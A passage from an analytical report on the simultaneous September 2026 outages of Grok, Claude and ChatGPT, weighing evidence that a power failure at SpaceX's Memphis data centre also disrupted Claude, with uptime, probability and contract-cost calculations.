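| About 14:30 or 14:42 | 7:30 or 7:42 a.m. | ChatGPT | First complaints | Users: 14:30 on Downdetector, via Engadget; 14:42 on Outage.Report |
| 14:43 or 14:58 | 7:43 or 7:58 a.m. | ChatGPT, Codex | Fault begins | OpenAI: 14:43 in its statement to WIRED; 14:58 via Pulsetic |
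| 15:17 or 15:50 | 8:17 or 8:50 a.m. | ChatGPT, Codex | Remedy in place | OpenAI: 15:17 in its statement to WIRED; 15:50 via Pulsetic |
| 15:25 | 8:25 a.m. | Claude | All but two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, have recovered | Anthropic, via IsDown |
| 15:40 | 8:40 a.m. | All three | Complaints fall sharply | Downdetector users, via Tom's Guide |
| Shortly after 16:00 | Shortly after 9:00 a.m. | Claude | Brief trouble with another model, Sonnet 5 | WIRED |
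| 16:06 | 9:06 a.m. | Claude | Fix in place | Anthropic, via IsDown |
| 16:16 | 9:16 a.m. | Claude | Errors end; Anthropic announces it at 16:23 | Anthropic, via IsDown |
| 16:55 | 9:55 a.m. | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI declares the incident resolved | OpenAI, via Pulsetic |
| 17:05 or 17:07 | 10:05 or 10:07 a.m. | Grok | Service restored | SpaceXAI: 17:05 via WIRED; 17:07 via eWeek |

eWeek calculated that all three services were in trouble together for 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from 14:43, when OpenAI's routing error began, to 16:16, when Claude recovered, so the figure treats ChatGPT as affected throughout. If ChatGPT's fault really ended at 15:17, the three overlapped for only 34 minutes. Grok and Claude overlapped for much longer, two hours and 46 minutes.

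The services also recovered at different speeds. At 15:49, Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, reported that ChatGPT was coming back and that most Claude models had recovered. SpaceXAI's page still listed only an outage for Grok, and the company did not declare it over for another hour and a quarter. OpenAI said in its closing notice that some people who control Codex from a phone might have to pair the phone again.

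### Which parts of Grok failed

A copy of SpaceXAI's *Service Status* from during the outage lists 13 parts of the service. SpaceXAI had marked eight of them as failed:

- Grok on the web, on iOS, on Android and inside X
- Grok Build, a programming tool
- the plugins for office software
- the API's two American regions, us-east-1 and us-west-2

It had marked the other five as available: single sign-on, the API console, the documentation, the company website and the API's European region, eu-west-1.

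This split is consistent with a loss of the chips that run the models, and so is the error message. Android Authority reported that users who sent Grok a question got the reply "This model is unavailable. Please try a different model." Some of SpaceXAI's software was therefore still receiving and answering requests, even though it had no model to pass them to.

Both American regions failed, although their names suggest an eastern and a western location and Memphis is on neither coast. The most likely explanation is that a region's name describes where a request enters SpaceXAI's network, and that requests to both regions went to the same GPUs in Memphis. A developer might reasonably have used one region as a backup for the other, but if this explanation is right, switching between them that morning did not help.

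Europe is harder to interpret, because the region may have been working or its label may have been out of date. The status page has a section for automatic readings from all three regions, which are supposed to appear even when staff have declared no incident. In the surviving copy, every reading is blank. The monitoring system may have been down too, but saved web pages often lose their live data, so the blanks are weak evidence.

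Even if the European region was working, it evidently could not take over the American traffic. A region sized for European customers would have had capacity for only a fraction of that traffic, and SpaceXAI may not have set up automatic failover between the regions.

The list of failed parts doesn't show what caused the outage. A power cut, a cooling failure, a cut network cable or a faulty software update sent to every American GPU could have produced the same list. The list also doesn't show which of the two Memphis sites was involved. The location comes from SpaceXAI's apology. The label "outage" doesn't distinguish between a product that fails on every request and one that fails on most of them.

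OpenAI's list of affected services that morning included login, conversations, search, file uploads and voice mode, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude down as AI services experience outage* (2026). Grok's sign-in stayed up while ChatGPT's failed, as one would expect if OpenAI's fault was in routing and SpaceXAI's was in the machines that run the models.

### The apology and the promise

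While Grok was down, SpaceXAI told users little except that it was working to restore service "as quickly as possible." When it closed the incident, it wrote that "traffic is healthy again," according to WIRED.

Later that day, SpaceXAI apologized in a post on X to Grok's users for the trouble that followed "an outage at our Memphis compute center this morning," and also to its compute partners. It added that all systems were "functioning nominally," meaning as planned. Musk wrote in a separate post that the company was "taking corrective action to ensure this does not happen again," Engadget reported.

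Neither statement said what had failed. SpaceXAI named the location, but "outage" could mean a loss of electricity, cooling, network connections or the computers themselves. Musk's promise suggests that within hours the company had some idea of what to correct, but he didn't describe the corrective action. SpaceX did not respond to WIRED's request for comment.

SpaceXAI was still more forthcoming about location than Anthropic, which mentioned only an infrastructure issue.

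### What the complaint counts measure

News reports that day relied heavily on Downdetector. Tom's Guide reported more than 40,000 complaints for ChatGPT and 1,500 for Claude, and LADbible reported similar numbers for Grok and Claude. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported more than 35,000 ChatGPT complaints in the United States and 2,800 in India, or about 38,000 in total. The figures probably differ because reporters checked Downdetector at different times as its counts changed.

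On these figures, ChatGPT had about 27 times as many complaints as Grok. But Grok's outage lasted more than six times as long as OpenAI's routing error, and it probably affected a larger share of users, since OpenAI described ChatGPT as unavailable only "for some users."

The mismatch arises mainly because a service with more users gets more complaints for the same fault. Few users complain, though, and 1,500 complaints among Grok's roughly 117 million monthly users is about one for every 78,000 people. A small change in people's willingness to report a problem could double or halve the count. Reuters' *ChatGPT back up after a brief outage, Downdetector shows* (2026), about an earlier incident, cautions that the number of people affected may differ from Downdetector's figures because users submit the reports.

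In that earlier ChatGPT outage, on February 3, Downdetector's count peaked at more than 13,000, and the disruption lasted an hour and 32 minutes, according to Outage.Report. In September, a routing error that lasted about a third as long led to three times as many complaints. The counts alone don't explain the difference. ChatGPT may have had more users by then, or the September fault may have affected a larger share of them. News of a general AI outage may also have sent more people to Downdetector.

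Other trackers differ on which service had more complaints. Pulsetic's reports for ChatGPT peaked at 11 an hour, while its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows a peak of 185 an hour for Claude. Pulsetic sells monitoring to technical teams, and its users may be more likely to depend on Claude. Outage.Report's peak for ChatGPT was about 14 a minute, far more than Pulsetic's but far less than Downdetector's totals imply.

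Complaints are also a poor guide to when an outage ends. At 15:40 UTC, Tom's Guide reported that they had fallen steeply for all the services and suggested that the problem might already be over, but Grok stayed down for almost another hour and a half. People had presumably reported the failure once and not again.

User complaints can suggest an outage where there may be none. Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew hundreds of complaints that morning, but Google confirmed no outage. Some users may have had real trouble with Gemini, and others may have reported it because they had read that AI was down everywhere.

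Downdetector's map is little help in locating a fault because it shows where the affected users are. Android Authority noted that complaints about Grok were heaviest in New York and Atlanta, with others from Chicago, Seattle, Los Angeles and elsewhere. A failure in Memphis would look much the same on the map as one in Virginia or Oregon.

### How much downtime was it?

Grok's three hours and 37 minutes come to 217 minutes. September has 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, and a service with an uptime target of 99.9% may be down for 0.1% of that time:

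43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

The outage used up that allowance five times over. It also set a ceiling on Grok's uptime for the month:

1 − 217 / 43,200 = 99.5%

Grok could reach that figure only if nothing else failed in September. To bring Grok's average uptime back to 99.9%, SpaceXAI would need 217,000 minutes, or about five months, with no other downtime. If Grok started failing at 13:00, when the first complaints came in, the outage lasted 247 minutes and its highest possible uptime for September drops to 99.4%.

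The same calculation for Claude, from 13:23 to 16:16, gives 173 minutes of downtime and an uptime of 99.6%. This overstates the downtime, because most of the affected models had recovered by 15:25 and Anthropic described elevated errors rather than a complete failure. If, for illustration, half of all requests failed on average during that period, the equivalent downtime would be about 87 minutes, still twice the allowance.

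Whether ChatGPT could still have met a 99.9% uptime target for September depends on which of OpenAI's times one uses. A 34-minute fault fits within the 43.2 minutes of downtime that the target allows, but if the trouble lasted from 14:43 to 16:55, the total of 132 minutes exceeds it. A customer checking a provider's uptime figures therefore needs to know how the provider decides when an incident ends.

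ChatGPT also had long interruptions. Outage.Report counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months through September 3, totaling 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime, or about 99.7% uptime. However, the tracker relies partly on user reports, and some of the incidents were minor. The average ChatGPT incident lasted about an hour, compared with more than three and a half hours for Grok.

All these percentages describe services, while a data center's uptime target applies to a site, and the two can differ widely. A large site takes so long to restart that Grok's 217 minutes could have come from an interruption in Memphis of almost any length up to about three and a half hours.

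## Which partner services failed, and whether the outages shared a cause

SpaceXAI apologized to "our impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage almost certainly affected at least one outside company, though no tenant is known to have said so publicly. Claude, ChatGPT and the programming tool Cursor all failed that morning. Reporters and users proposed several explanations, including problems at the large cloud and network companies that many AI services share.

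### A fault at Microsoft Azure

The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, citing 9to5Google, reported that a suspected fault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, appeared to have caused the outages at Grok, Claude and ChatGPT. All three rely on Azure for some of their work, it wrote, so a failed computing region, network layer or identity service (which checks who is signing in) could have affected them all. The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026) reported that Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, and several other Microsoft 365 services were recovering from a worldwide disruption.

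Other reporting did not support this. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that none of Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud had reported downtime that day. *Nobody Will Say Why Every Major AI Chatbot Suddenly Went Down Yesterday* (Landymore, 2026) says that The Register also saw no sign of trouble at Azure.

The way the services failed is better evidence against a shared Azure fault than a clean status page, because cloud companies can be slow to admit faults. SpaceXAI located Grok's fault in its own building in Memphis, which Microsoft doesn't run. A broken identity service should have stopped people from signing in, but Grok's sign-on kept working while its models failed. ChatGPT, which Mathrubhumi counted among Azure's heavy users, kept working for 80 minutes after Claude's errors began. Azure could still have contributed separately to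 Claude's or ChatGPT's trouble, but no company has suggested it did.

### A fault at Cloudflare

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare's network to block attacks and deliver pages faster. When the network fails, people can't reach those sites even if the sites' own servers are working. Landymore described Cloudflare as a provider that the three AI companies share, which made it an obvious candidate for a shared cause of the outages.

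Cloudflare told The Register and ITPro that it was "not experiencing any significant service disruptions" and that any report to the contrary was wrong. Cloudflare has an obvious interest in saying so, but the error reports support it. Anthropic's fullest list of affected models included seven, all from its Opus, Fable and Mythos families, and none of its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. Users reach all of these models through the same website or API, so a failure there would have blocked Sonnet along with Opus. Grok's users got a message that the model was unavailable, which means their questions had reached SpaceXAI's software.

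News reports made this pattern harder to see. Landymore wrote that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were down, which matches Anthropic's update of 15:25 UTC, when the other models had already recovered. Engadget listed Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the three models named in Anthropic's first notice.

### Whether Memphis took down Claude

Landymore and ITPro raised the possibility that the Memphis outage had spread to SpaceXAI's customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, claimed that the Memphis outage had caused Claude's, but withdrew the claim the same day. The withdrawal doesn't show that the claim was false.

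An outage in Memphis could plausibly disrupt Claude, because Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, so a failure there could reduce the number of requests Claude can answer. If Anthropic had no spare chips elsewhere with the same models loaded, some requests would fail.

The wording of the apology also suggests that the outage affected Anthropic. SpaceXAI wrote "partners", in the plural, and Anthropic and Reflection were the only known outside tenants already paying for chips in Memphis. Google's payments were not due to start until October. An IDC (2026) analysis dated the day of the outage treated Cursor as already under Musk's control, and SpaceXAI would be unlikely to count a company in its own group as an outside partner. If the plural was literal, Anthropic was probably one of the companies affected.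 But SpaceXAI may have used the plural loosely, or Google may have been testing its chips before its payments began.

Even if Anthropic did lose chips, Claude's users might not have noticed, because the chips could have been training a new model or Anthropic could have moved the work elsewhere. SpaceXAI would have owed Anthropic an apology in either case.

Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure issue, according to Xinhua. That could mean a power failure in a rented building or a bad software setting on Anthropic's own servers. Engadget reported that the company hadn't said whether the problem was connected to SpaceXAI's data center. IDC, writing about a separate dispute over Cursor, argued that access to SpaceX's chips gave Anthropic a reason to preserve the relationship. That reason could also have discouraged Anthropic from publicly blaming SpaceX, so its silence is weak evidence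 about whether the data center was involved.

### What Claude's errors looked like

IsDown's summary of the incident mentions "529 Overloaded" errors. Anthropic's API returns this code when it has more requests than it can handle, as would happen if a large group of chips went offline. But an AI program wrote the summary, and the code doesn't appear in the notices that IsDown copied. IsDown also reports 529 errors for a Claude outage on August 24, when SpaceXAI announced no trouble in Memphis, so we can't tell from the code alone why capacity ran short.

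The list of affected models has the same weakness. Anthropic's first notice on September 3 named Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. That fits a loss of chips, since larger models need more chips for each copy and should be affected first. But Anthropic named the same three models in an incident on September 22, so they may run short of capacity more often than the others, whatever the reason.

At 13:41, 15 minutes after its first notice, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause. The company took about 20 minutes to reach the same stage on both August 24 and September 22, so the speed is only weak evidence that the cause was obvious, for example because SpaceX had called to report a problem.

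Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Unrelated outages could easily end at different times, but the gap doesn't rule out a shared cause in Memphis. Anthropic may have moved Claude to chips from Amazon or Google, or SpaceXAI may have restored Anthropic's halls first. Anthropic wrote that it had "deployed" a fix at 16:06, which suggests a software or routing change more than a chiller repair. But Anthropic could also have deployed a routing change to work around the loss of a building.

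### Which Memphis site failed

In its apology, SpaceXAI referred to one "Memphis compute center" without naming it. Grok's failure points to Colossus 2, because Anthropic's contract covered all of Colossus 1 and left no computing capacity there for Grok. Willison recorded Musk's statement that training had already moved to Colossus 2. Musk didn't mention inference, so his statement alone doesn't rule out that some of Grok still ran at Colossus 1.

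However, the public evidence that Anthropic uses Memphis to answer Claude's users concerns Colossus 1. The main gap in the Memphis explanation is that Claude is known to have depended on that site, while Grok probably depended on the other one.

Anthropic's chips at Colossus 2 could fill the gap. It appears to rent about 105,000 GPUs there. If they are all Blackwell chips, each equal to about two and a half H100s, together they equal about 260,000 H100s, compared with 276,000 for the whole of Colossus 1. Anthropic could then have lost nearly half of its Memphis capacity from a failure at Colossus 2 alone. The effect on Claude would depend on whether Anthropic used those chips for inference, which it hasn't disclosed, and on how much of the site failed. Colossus 2 has several buildings, and a fault in one power feed might stop only some of the halls.

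Both sites could also have failed together. They are more than ten miles apart, so this would probably require a fault in something they share, such as the regional grid or a network link. SpaceXAI's post on X mentioned a single "compute center", which suggests that only one failed, but the post was hurried and its wording may not be precise.

### Why the recorded start times don't settle the order

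Claude's recorded errors began at 13:23 and Grok's at 13:30. The two times probably measure different things, so the gap isn't strong evidence that Claude failed before the Memphis outage that supposedly caused its failure.

Staff usually post a first notice on the status page after noticing a problem, then use their error logs to work out when it began. Anthropic published both times for September 3, reporting that the errors began at 13:23 and the first notice went up at 13:26. The only official start time for Grok is 13:30, which WIRED reported as the time SpaceXAI posted that it was investigating.

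In earlier incidents, Anthropic posted its first notice minutes after errors began. On June 16, errors began at 17:23, six minutes before the first notice, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The delay was 21 minutes on September 29, when users also had trouble signing in and starting new chats, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026).

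The table lists the known incidents from June to September 2026 that affected several Claude models or products. Many of the July and August entries come from Pulsetic, whose copies of Anthropic's notices often give only the time of the first notice. The table leaves out the early detection times that Pulsetic advertises, because they need checking. For example, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) credits the service with detecting the July 30 incident 580 minutes before Anthropic acknowledged it, but that would have been at 20:17 on July 29, in the middle of the previous incident, which Pulsetic's *Incident #6018* (2026) covers.

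| Date in 2026 | Errors began (UTC) | First notice (UTC) | What failed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 16 | 17:23 | 17:29 | All Sonnet and Opus models | Anthropic |
| July 7 | Not stated | 20:02 | Some models | Pulsetic |
| July 8 | 17:45 | 18:00 | Some models | Pulsetic |
| July 25 | Not stated | 18:40 | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 | Pulsetic |
| July 29 | Not stated | 19:49 | Multiple models | Pulsetic |
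| July 30 | Not stated | 05:57 | Many models | Pulsetic |
| August 5 | Not stated | 07:05 | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Pulsetic |
| August 13 | Not stated | 14:33 | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 | Pulsetic |
| August 24 | 04:50 | 05:06 | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and others | Anthropic |
| September 3 | 13:23 | 13:26 | Seven Opus, Fable and Mythos models | ITPro for the start, IsDown for the notice |
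| September 22 | 00:50 | 00:57 | Mythos and Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| September 29 | 14:00 | 14:21 | Website, apps, API and sign-in | Anthropic |

Excluding September 3, five incidents have both times, with delays of 6, 15, 16, 7 and 21 minutes, an average of 13. SpaceXAI may be faster or slower than Anthropic at posting notices, but if it took about as long, Grok began to fail between 13:09 and 13:24, probably before Claude did. Complaints about Grok on Downdetector from about 13:00 are consistent with an early start.

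Even exact failure times for both services would not establish whether the outages shared a cause. When cooling fails, one hall can overheat several minutes before the next, so a tenant's service might fail before the owner's. Equipment logs from Memphis could settle the question by showing whether anything there had broken by 13:23, but SpaceXAI hasn't published them.

### Cursor, Google and Reflection

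Cursor gave the clearest public account of one service's outage disrupting another. At 14:17 UTC it blamed "an upstream Anthropic issue", according to *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026), a copy of Cursor's notices published by the monitoring service Pingoru. Cursor lets programmers choose among several companies' models, and some requests for five of Anthropic's Opus and Fable models were failing. The errors affected its code editor, command-line tool, cloud agents and automations. Cursor declared the problem over at 16:31, 15 minutes after Claude recovered. 9to5Google reported that Cursor blamed Grok's outage as well as Claude's.

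These statements describe failures in software that depends on other software. When Anthropic returns an error to Cursor, the programmer using Cursor sees a failure, whether Anthropic has lost the use of a building in Memphis or made a mistake in its own code. Cursor also uses chips at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, but it didn't mention losing any of its own computing power in its notice. Whoever wrote the notice may have known only what Anthropic's status page showed.

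Neither Google nor Reflection appears to have commented on the Memphis outage. Google had little reason to, since its lease payments had not yet begun. 9to5Google reported that Google never declared a Gemini outage, and CircleID found no Gemini incident in Google's service history. Reflection's silence is even weaker evidence of whether the outage affected it. Other people run its models on their own machines, so it could lose a training run in Memphis without the public noticing.

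### Whether Grok's and Claude's users overloaded ChatGPT

OpenAI isn't among SpaceX's known tenants, so a fault in Memphis had no obvious way to affect ChatGPT directly. Some users on X suggested that people who couldn't use Grok or Claude went to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it, which ITPro described as a potential domino effect.

The order of events fits that explanation. OpenAI dates the start of its fault to 14:43, 73 minutes after SpaceXAI reported Grok's and 80 minutes after Claude's errors began. But by then it was mid-morning in New York and people on the West Coast were starting work, so demand was probably rising anyway.

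OpenAI blamed "a routing error", which a surge in traffic could have exposed. If routing software keeps sending requests to full servers, they fail even though other servers have room, and such a flaw may appear only under unusually heavy load. But OpenAI didn't mention heavy traffic, and it had little reason to hide that its rivals' customers were rushing to its product.

The size of the surge also counts against the theory. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Even if all of Grok's roughly 117 million monthly users had switched to ChatGPT that morning, they would have added about 15% to that figure, and most of them would not have been using Grok in that hour. Claude's users may have added more load, because programmers who work with AI agents send far more requests than people who chat. Some of those programmers could have moved from Claude Code to Codex, which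 failed along with ChatGPT.

The timing of the recovery is harder to reconcile with an overload. OpenAI told reporters that it had a fix in place by about 15:17. Grok and some of Claude's models were still down then, so any users who had switched to ChatGPT still had a reason to stay. If those users had overloaded the service, a quick recovery would have been difficult. OpenAI could have added servers or turned some users away, but correcting a routing mistake is a simpler explanation. Xinhua reported a second period of errors, which weakens this argument a little because the first fix may not have held. A surge may have exposed a flaw in OpenAI's routing, but there is no direct evidence that one did.

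### How likely is a coincidence?

While the services were still down, Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. Claude's record makes it possible to estimate how unusual that is.

Apart from September 3, the table has 11 incidents in the 122 days from June 1 to September 30. Suppose they start at random times. The chance that one starts within ten minutes of a given moment, before or after, is the daily rate multiplied by the share of a day that this 20-minute window covers:

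11 / 122 × 20 / 1,440 = 0.00125, or about 0.13%

This is roughly one chance in 800. The count is a minimum, because Anthropic may have had other incidents of the same kind. At six a month, the chance rises to about 0.3%:

6 / 30 × 20 / 1,440 = 0.0028

Outages don't start at random times. Eight of the 11 incidents began, or were first reported by Anthropic, between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Pacific time, when more Americans are working, and Grok also failed during those hours. Counting only those eight incidents and those hours puts the chance of a coincidence at about 0.18%. The ten-minute window is also somewhat arbitrary. If Grok began to fail at 13:00, the two starts were 23 minutes apart, and a window of 30 minutes on each side would be fairer. With that window, the chance is 0.4% at the recorded rate of incidents and 0.8% at six incidents a month. The chance stays below 1% under all of these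 changes.

A coincidence is more plausible for ChatGPT, because its fault started more than an hour later. Outage.Report counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to September 3. At that rate, the chance that one would start during Grok's 217-minute outage is about 0.9%, seven times the basic figure for Claude.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 0.13% that a link between Grok's and Claude's outages is 99.87% certain. The figure is the chance of such close timing if the outages were unrelated. How likely they are to be related, given the timing, also depends on how plausible a link was in the first place. Suppose that, before looking at the clock, someone put the chance that a serious failure in Memphis would visibly disrupt Claude at 10%. Suppose also that such a disruption would always start within ten minutes. With a 0.3% chance of coincidence, the probability of a link becomes:

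0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.003) = 97%

The 10% is only an illustration, and the 0.3% is probably too low for this purpose. People noticed this pair of outages because they overlapped. Many AI services have outages over a year, so somebody will eventually find two that start close together by chance. If allowing for that raised the chance of a coincidence to 5%, the same calculation would give a 69% chance of a shared cause.

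On fairly modest assumptions, the timing therefore makes it more likely than not that the outages were linked, but it doesn't show what linked them. Anthropic and SpaceXAI might both have depended on another supplier that failed that morning. The rented chips in Memphis are the best candidate because they are a known connection between the two companies, and SpaceXAI confirmed that the site had failed and that the failure had affected partners. As of early December 2026, neither company is known to have publicly confirmed or ruled out the connection.

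### What a full explanation would contain

OpenAI's postmortem of an earlier outage shows the kind of detail that is missing. On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora failed or worked badly from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI traced the outage to a new monitoring service that it had installed across its server clusters a few minutes earlier. The service made every server send demanding requests to Kubernetes, the software that manages the clusters. In the largest clusters, simultaneous requests from thousands of servers overwhelmed Kubernetes.

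OpenAI said its tests had missed the problem because it ran them on a smaller cluster, where the load was manageable. The problem also stayed hidden at first because servers keep a temporary copy of the addresses they use to find one another, so they kept working for a while after the management software failed. By the time the copies expired, the new service was running almost everywhere. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the overloaded management software to remove the service that was overloading it. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking some requests and adding capacity. The postmortem gave separate recovery times for each product and listed the changes OpenAI planned, including more gradual rollouts and an emergency way into the management software.

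A comparable account of September 3 would identify the Memphis building and the equipment that failed, explain why any backup did not take over, and give the times when power, cooling and computing stopped and returned. SpaceXAI could publish this without naming a customer. Anthropic could settle the question about Claude by stating whether the infrastructure that failed was in Memphis.

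## Repairs, contracts and later outages, September to December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, SpaceX was not known to have publicly explained the outage, described a repair or mentioned compensation for its tenants. A week after Musk promised corrective action, the press reported that construction work interfering with a power line may have caused the outage.

### The damaged power line

The explanation for the outage comes from The Information's second article on SpaceX's data centers, which 杨 summarized in Chinese on or about September 10. 杨 wrote that construction work accidentally affected a transmission line and the Memphis site lost power. 杨 named no source for this claim, and SpaceX is not known to have confirmed it.

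A power cut in Memphis fits the failures that morning, when Grok's models went down but its sign-on page kept working. It would also explain how Musk could promise a remedy within hours, because a construction accident is usually easier to identify than a software fault. At the time, SpaceX was putting up a third building at Colossus 2, and its new managers had begun to redesign parts of the existing sites. But 杨 didn't say which site lost power or which line the crew affected. The line could have belonged to the local utility or carried power from the turbines in Southaven.

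"Affected" is also vague. A crew might have cut a cable, or brought a crane so close to an overhead line that protective switches shut off the current. Staff can turn an undamaged line back on soon after checking it, but repairing a cut high-voltage cable usually takes much longer than a morning. If the crew did cut one, SpaceXAI probably restored power by another route.

Even if the report is right, it doesn't fully explain the outage, because a site with working backup power should survive the loss of one line. The batteries that Canary Media reported could, in theory, run Colossus 2 for hours. Perhaps the damage was between the batteries and the machines, SpaceXAI had set the batteries up only to smooth the load, or the failure was at Colossus 1. Each would need a different repair. Keeping construction crews away from power lines would make a repeat less likely, but another failed line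 could still shut the site down.

杨 also wrote that, according to SpaceX, the failure took some Grok models offline and had knock-on effects on tenants such as Anthropic and Google. If SpaceX did name Anthropic, that would be the best evidence so far that the Memphis outage disrupted the company. But the apology that Engadget quoted mentions only "compute partners", so 杨 or The Information may have added the two names as examples. Google could well have been affected. It didn't start paying its full fee until October, but SpaceX was already due to be supplying it with chips at a reduced fee, so Google may have had machines running in Memphis on September 3.

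Musk visited the Memphis data centers again on the Sunday after the outage, according to 杨. His managers' plans for more backup equipment and fuller testing may have been part of the corrective action he promised. But the overhaul had started before September 3, so it isn't clear what SpaceX did differently because of the outage.

### The third-quarter results

SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on October 20. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put total revenue at $14.6 billion and operating income at $2.79 billion, after an operating loss of $143 million in the second quarter. The AI segment, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", took in $7.56 billion, nearly triple the previous quarter's total. Gerut's article doesn't mention the outage.

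SpaceX's quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026), opens with a list of uncertainties that includes finishing data centers, obtaining enough power and managing "operational risks". SpaceX adds that discussing a risk does not indicate that it has occurred, so the list neither discloses the September outage nor rules out that it mattered.

The accounts are in any case a poor place to look for compensation. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, notes that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B is Anthropic. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so a full refund for an outage of 3.6 hours would have come to about $8 million:

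$5.03 billion × 3.6 / 2,208 = $8.2 million

That is about 0.06% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter. SpaceX could have paid it without having any reason to list it separately.

### Anthropic's larger commitment

Anthropic disclosed more about its relationship with SpaceX on October 26, when it filed its own registration statement for a share sale. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the two companies had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic had committed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, compared with about $45 billion under the May terms. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which was due in December.

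Anthropic also gave up its option to leave early. Under the original terms, either company could give 90 days' notice from about August 2026. If those terms had still applied in September, Anthropic could have given notice at once after the outage and left in early December. Under the amended terms, neither side can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

The changes are weak evidence that the outage did not bother Anthropic much. The filing gives only a range of dates for them, so the companies may have agreed to some before September 3. Anthropic was also short of chips and had few other places to get so many quickly. A tenant in that position may put up with an unreliable site, particularly if it can move urgent work elsewhere when the site fails.

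### The Google agreement and its deadline

SpaceX's next test came at the end of September, when it was due to finish delivering Google's chips. It had disclosed the agreement on June 5 in a supplement to its prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, quotes. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment:

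33 months × $920 million = $30.4 billion

This works out at about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice the average that Anthropic agreed to pay in May. Newer chips may explain some of the difference, but Google was also in a hurry. A Google spokesperson said the company needed "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, was even higher than expected, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Google also owns roughly 5% of SpaceX.

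Under its contract with Google, SpaceX was to add capacity through September at a reduced fee, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). If SpaceX had not delivered all the GPUs by September 30, it had one more month. After that, Google could cancel the contract or accept fewer chips and pay proportionally less.

Either company can also end the agreement on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. If Google gave notice on January 1, it could leave around April 1, after paying the full fee for six months. Those payments would total $5.5 billion, less than a fifth of the headline value.

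As far as is known, neither company has said publicly whether SpaceX met the September 30 delivery deadline. The outage came 27 days before the deadline. A few hours without power would not by itself have made SpaceX miss it, but repairs and extra checks could have slowed the installation of new machines.

*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) described Google as a paying tenant on November 26. The extra month had ended almost four weeks earlier, so Google had apparently not canceled. SpaceX may have delivered everything on time, finished in October, or delivered less than it promised and accepted a lower fee. The fourth-quarter results may help show which happened, because SpaceX would earn $2.76 billion from Google in that quarter if it had delivered everything by the start of October.

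### What downtime can cost a compute landlord

Cloud companies usually compensate customers for downtime with credits, which reduce a later bill. The public descriptions of SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google cover prices, chip counts and exit dates, but no uptime target or credit formula is publicly known. Such terms would normally be in the contracts, but SpaceX has not filed the Anthropic ones, and it told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that the rules did not require it to.

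Rent gives a rough sense of the amounts. In the passage of the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's full fee is $1.25 billion a month. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the fee comes to about $1.7 million an hour, and 3.6 hours of it to about $6 million:

$1.25 billion / 720 × 3.6 = $6.25 million

Revenue from Customer B averaged about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. At that rate, rent for the duration of the outage would be about $8 million. At $3.1 billion a month, rent for an outage of the same length would be about $15.5 million.

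These sums assume that Anthropic lost every chip it rented, at both sites, for the whole outage. It probably lost fewer, because SpaceXAI referred to a single compute center. The capacity Anthropic lost and any credit SpaceX owed it are not publicly known.

The credit formula could matter more than the length of the outage. Many cloud contracts set credits in steps instead of refunding the exact hours lost. Suppose a contract promised 99.9% uptime each month and returned 10% of the monthly fee if the provider missed the target. The outage limited September's uptime to at most 99.5%, so SpaceX would owe Anthropic $125 million, about 20 times the rent for the lost hours. If the same contract promised only 99%, SpaceX would owe nothing.

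Contracts of this kind also commonly excuse failures outside the provider's control. If the report about the power line is right, it would matter whose crew was at work and who owned the line. SpaceX would find it hard to use such an exclusion if its own contractor caused the accident on its own land, but it would have a better case if somebody else damaged the utility's line miles away.

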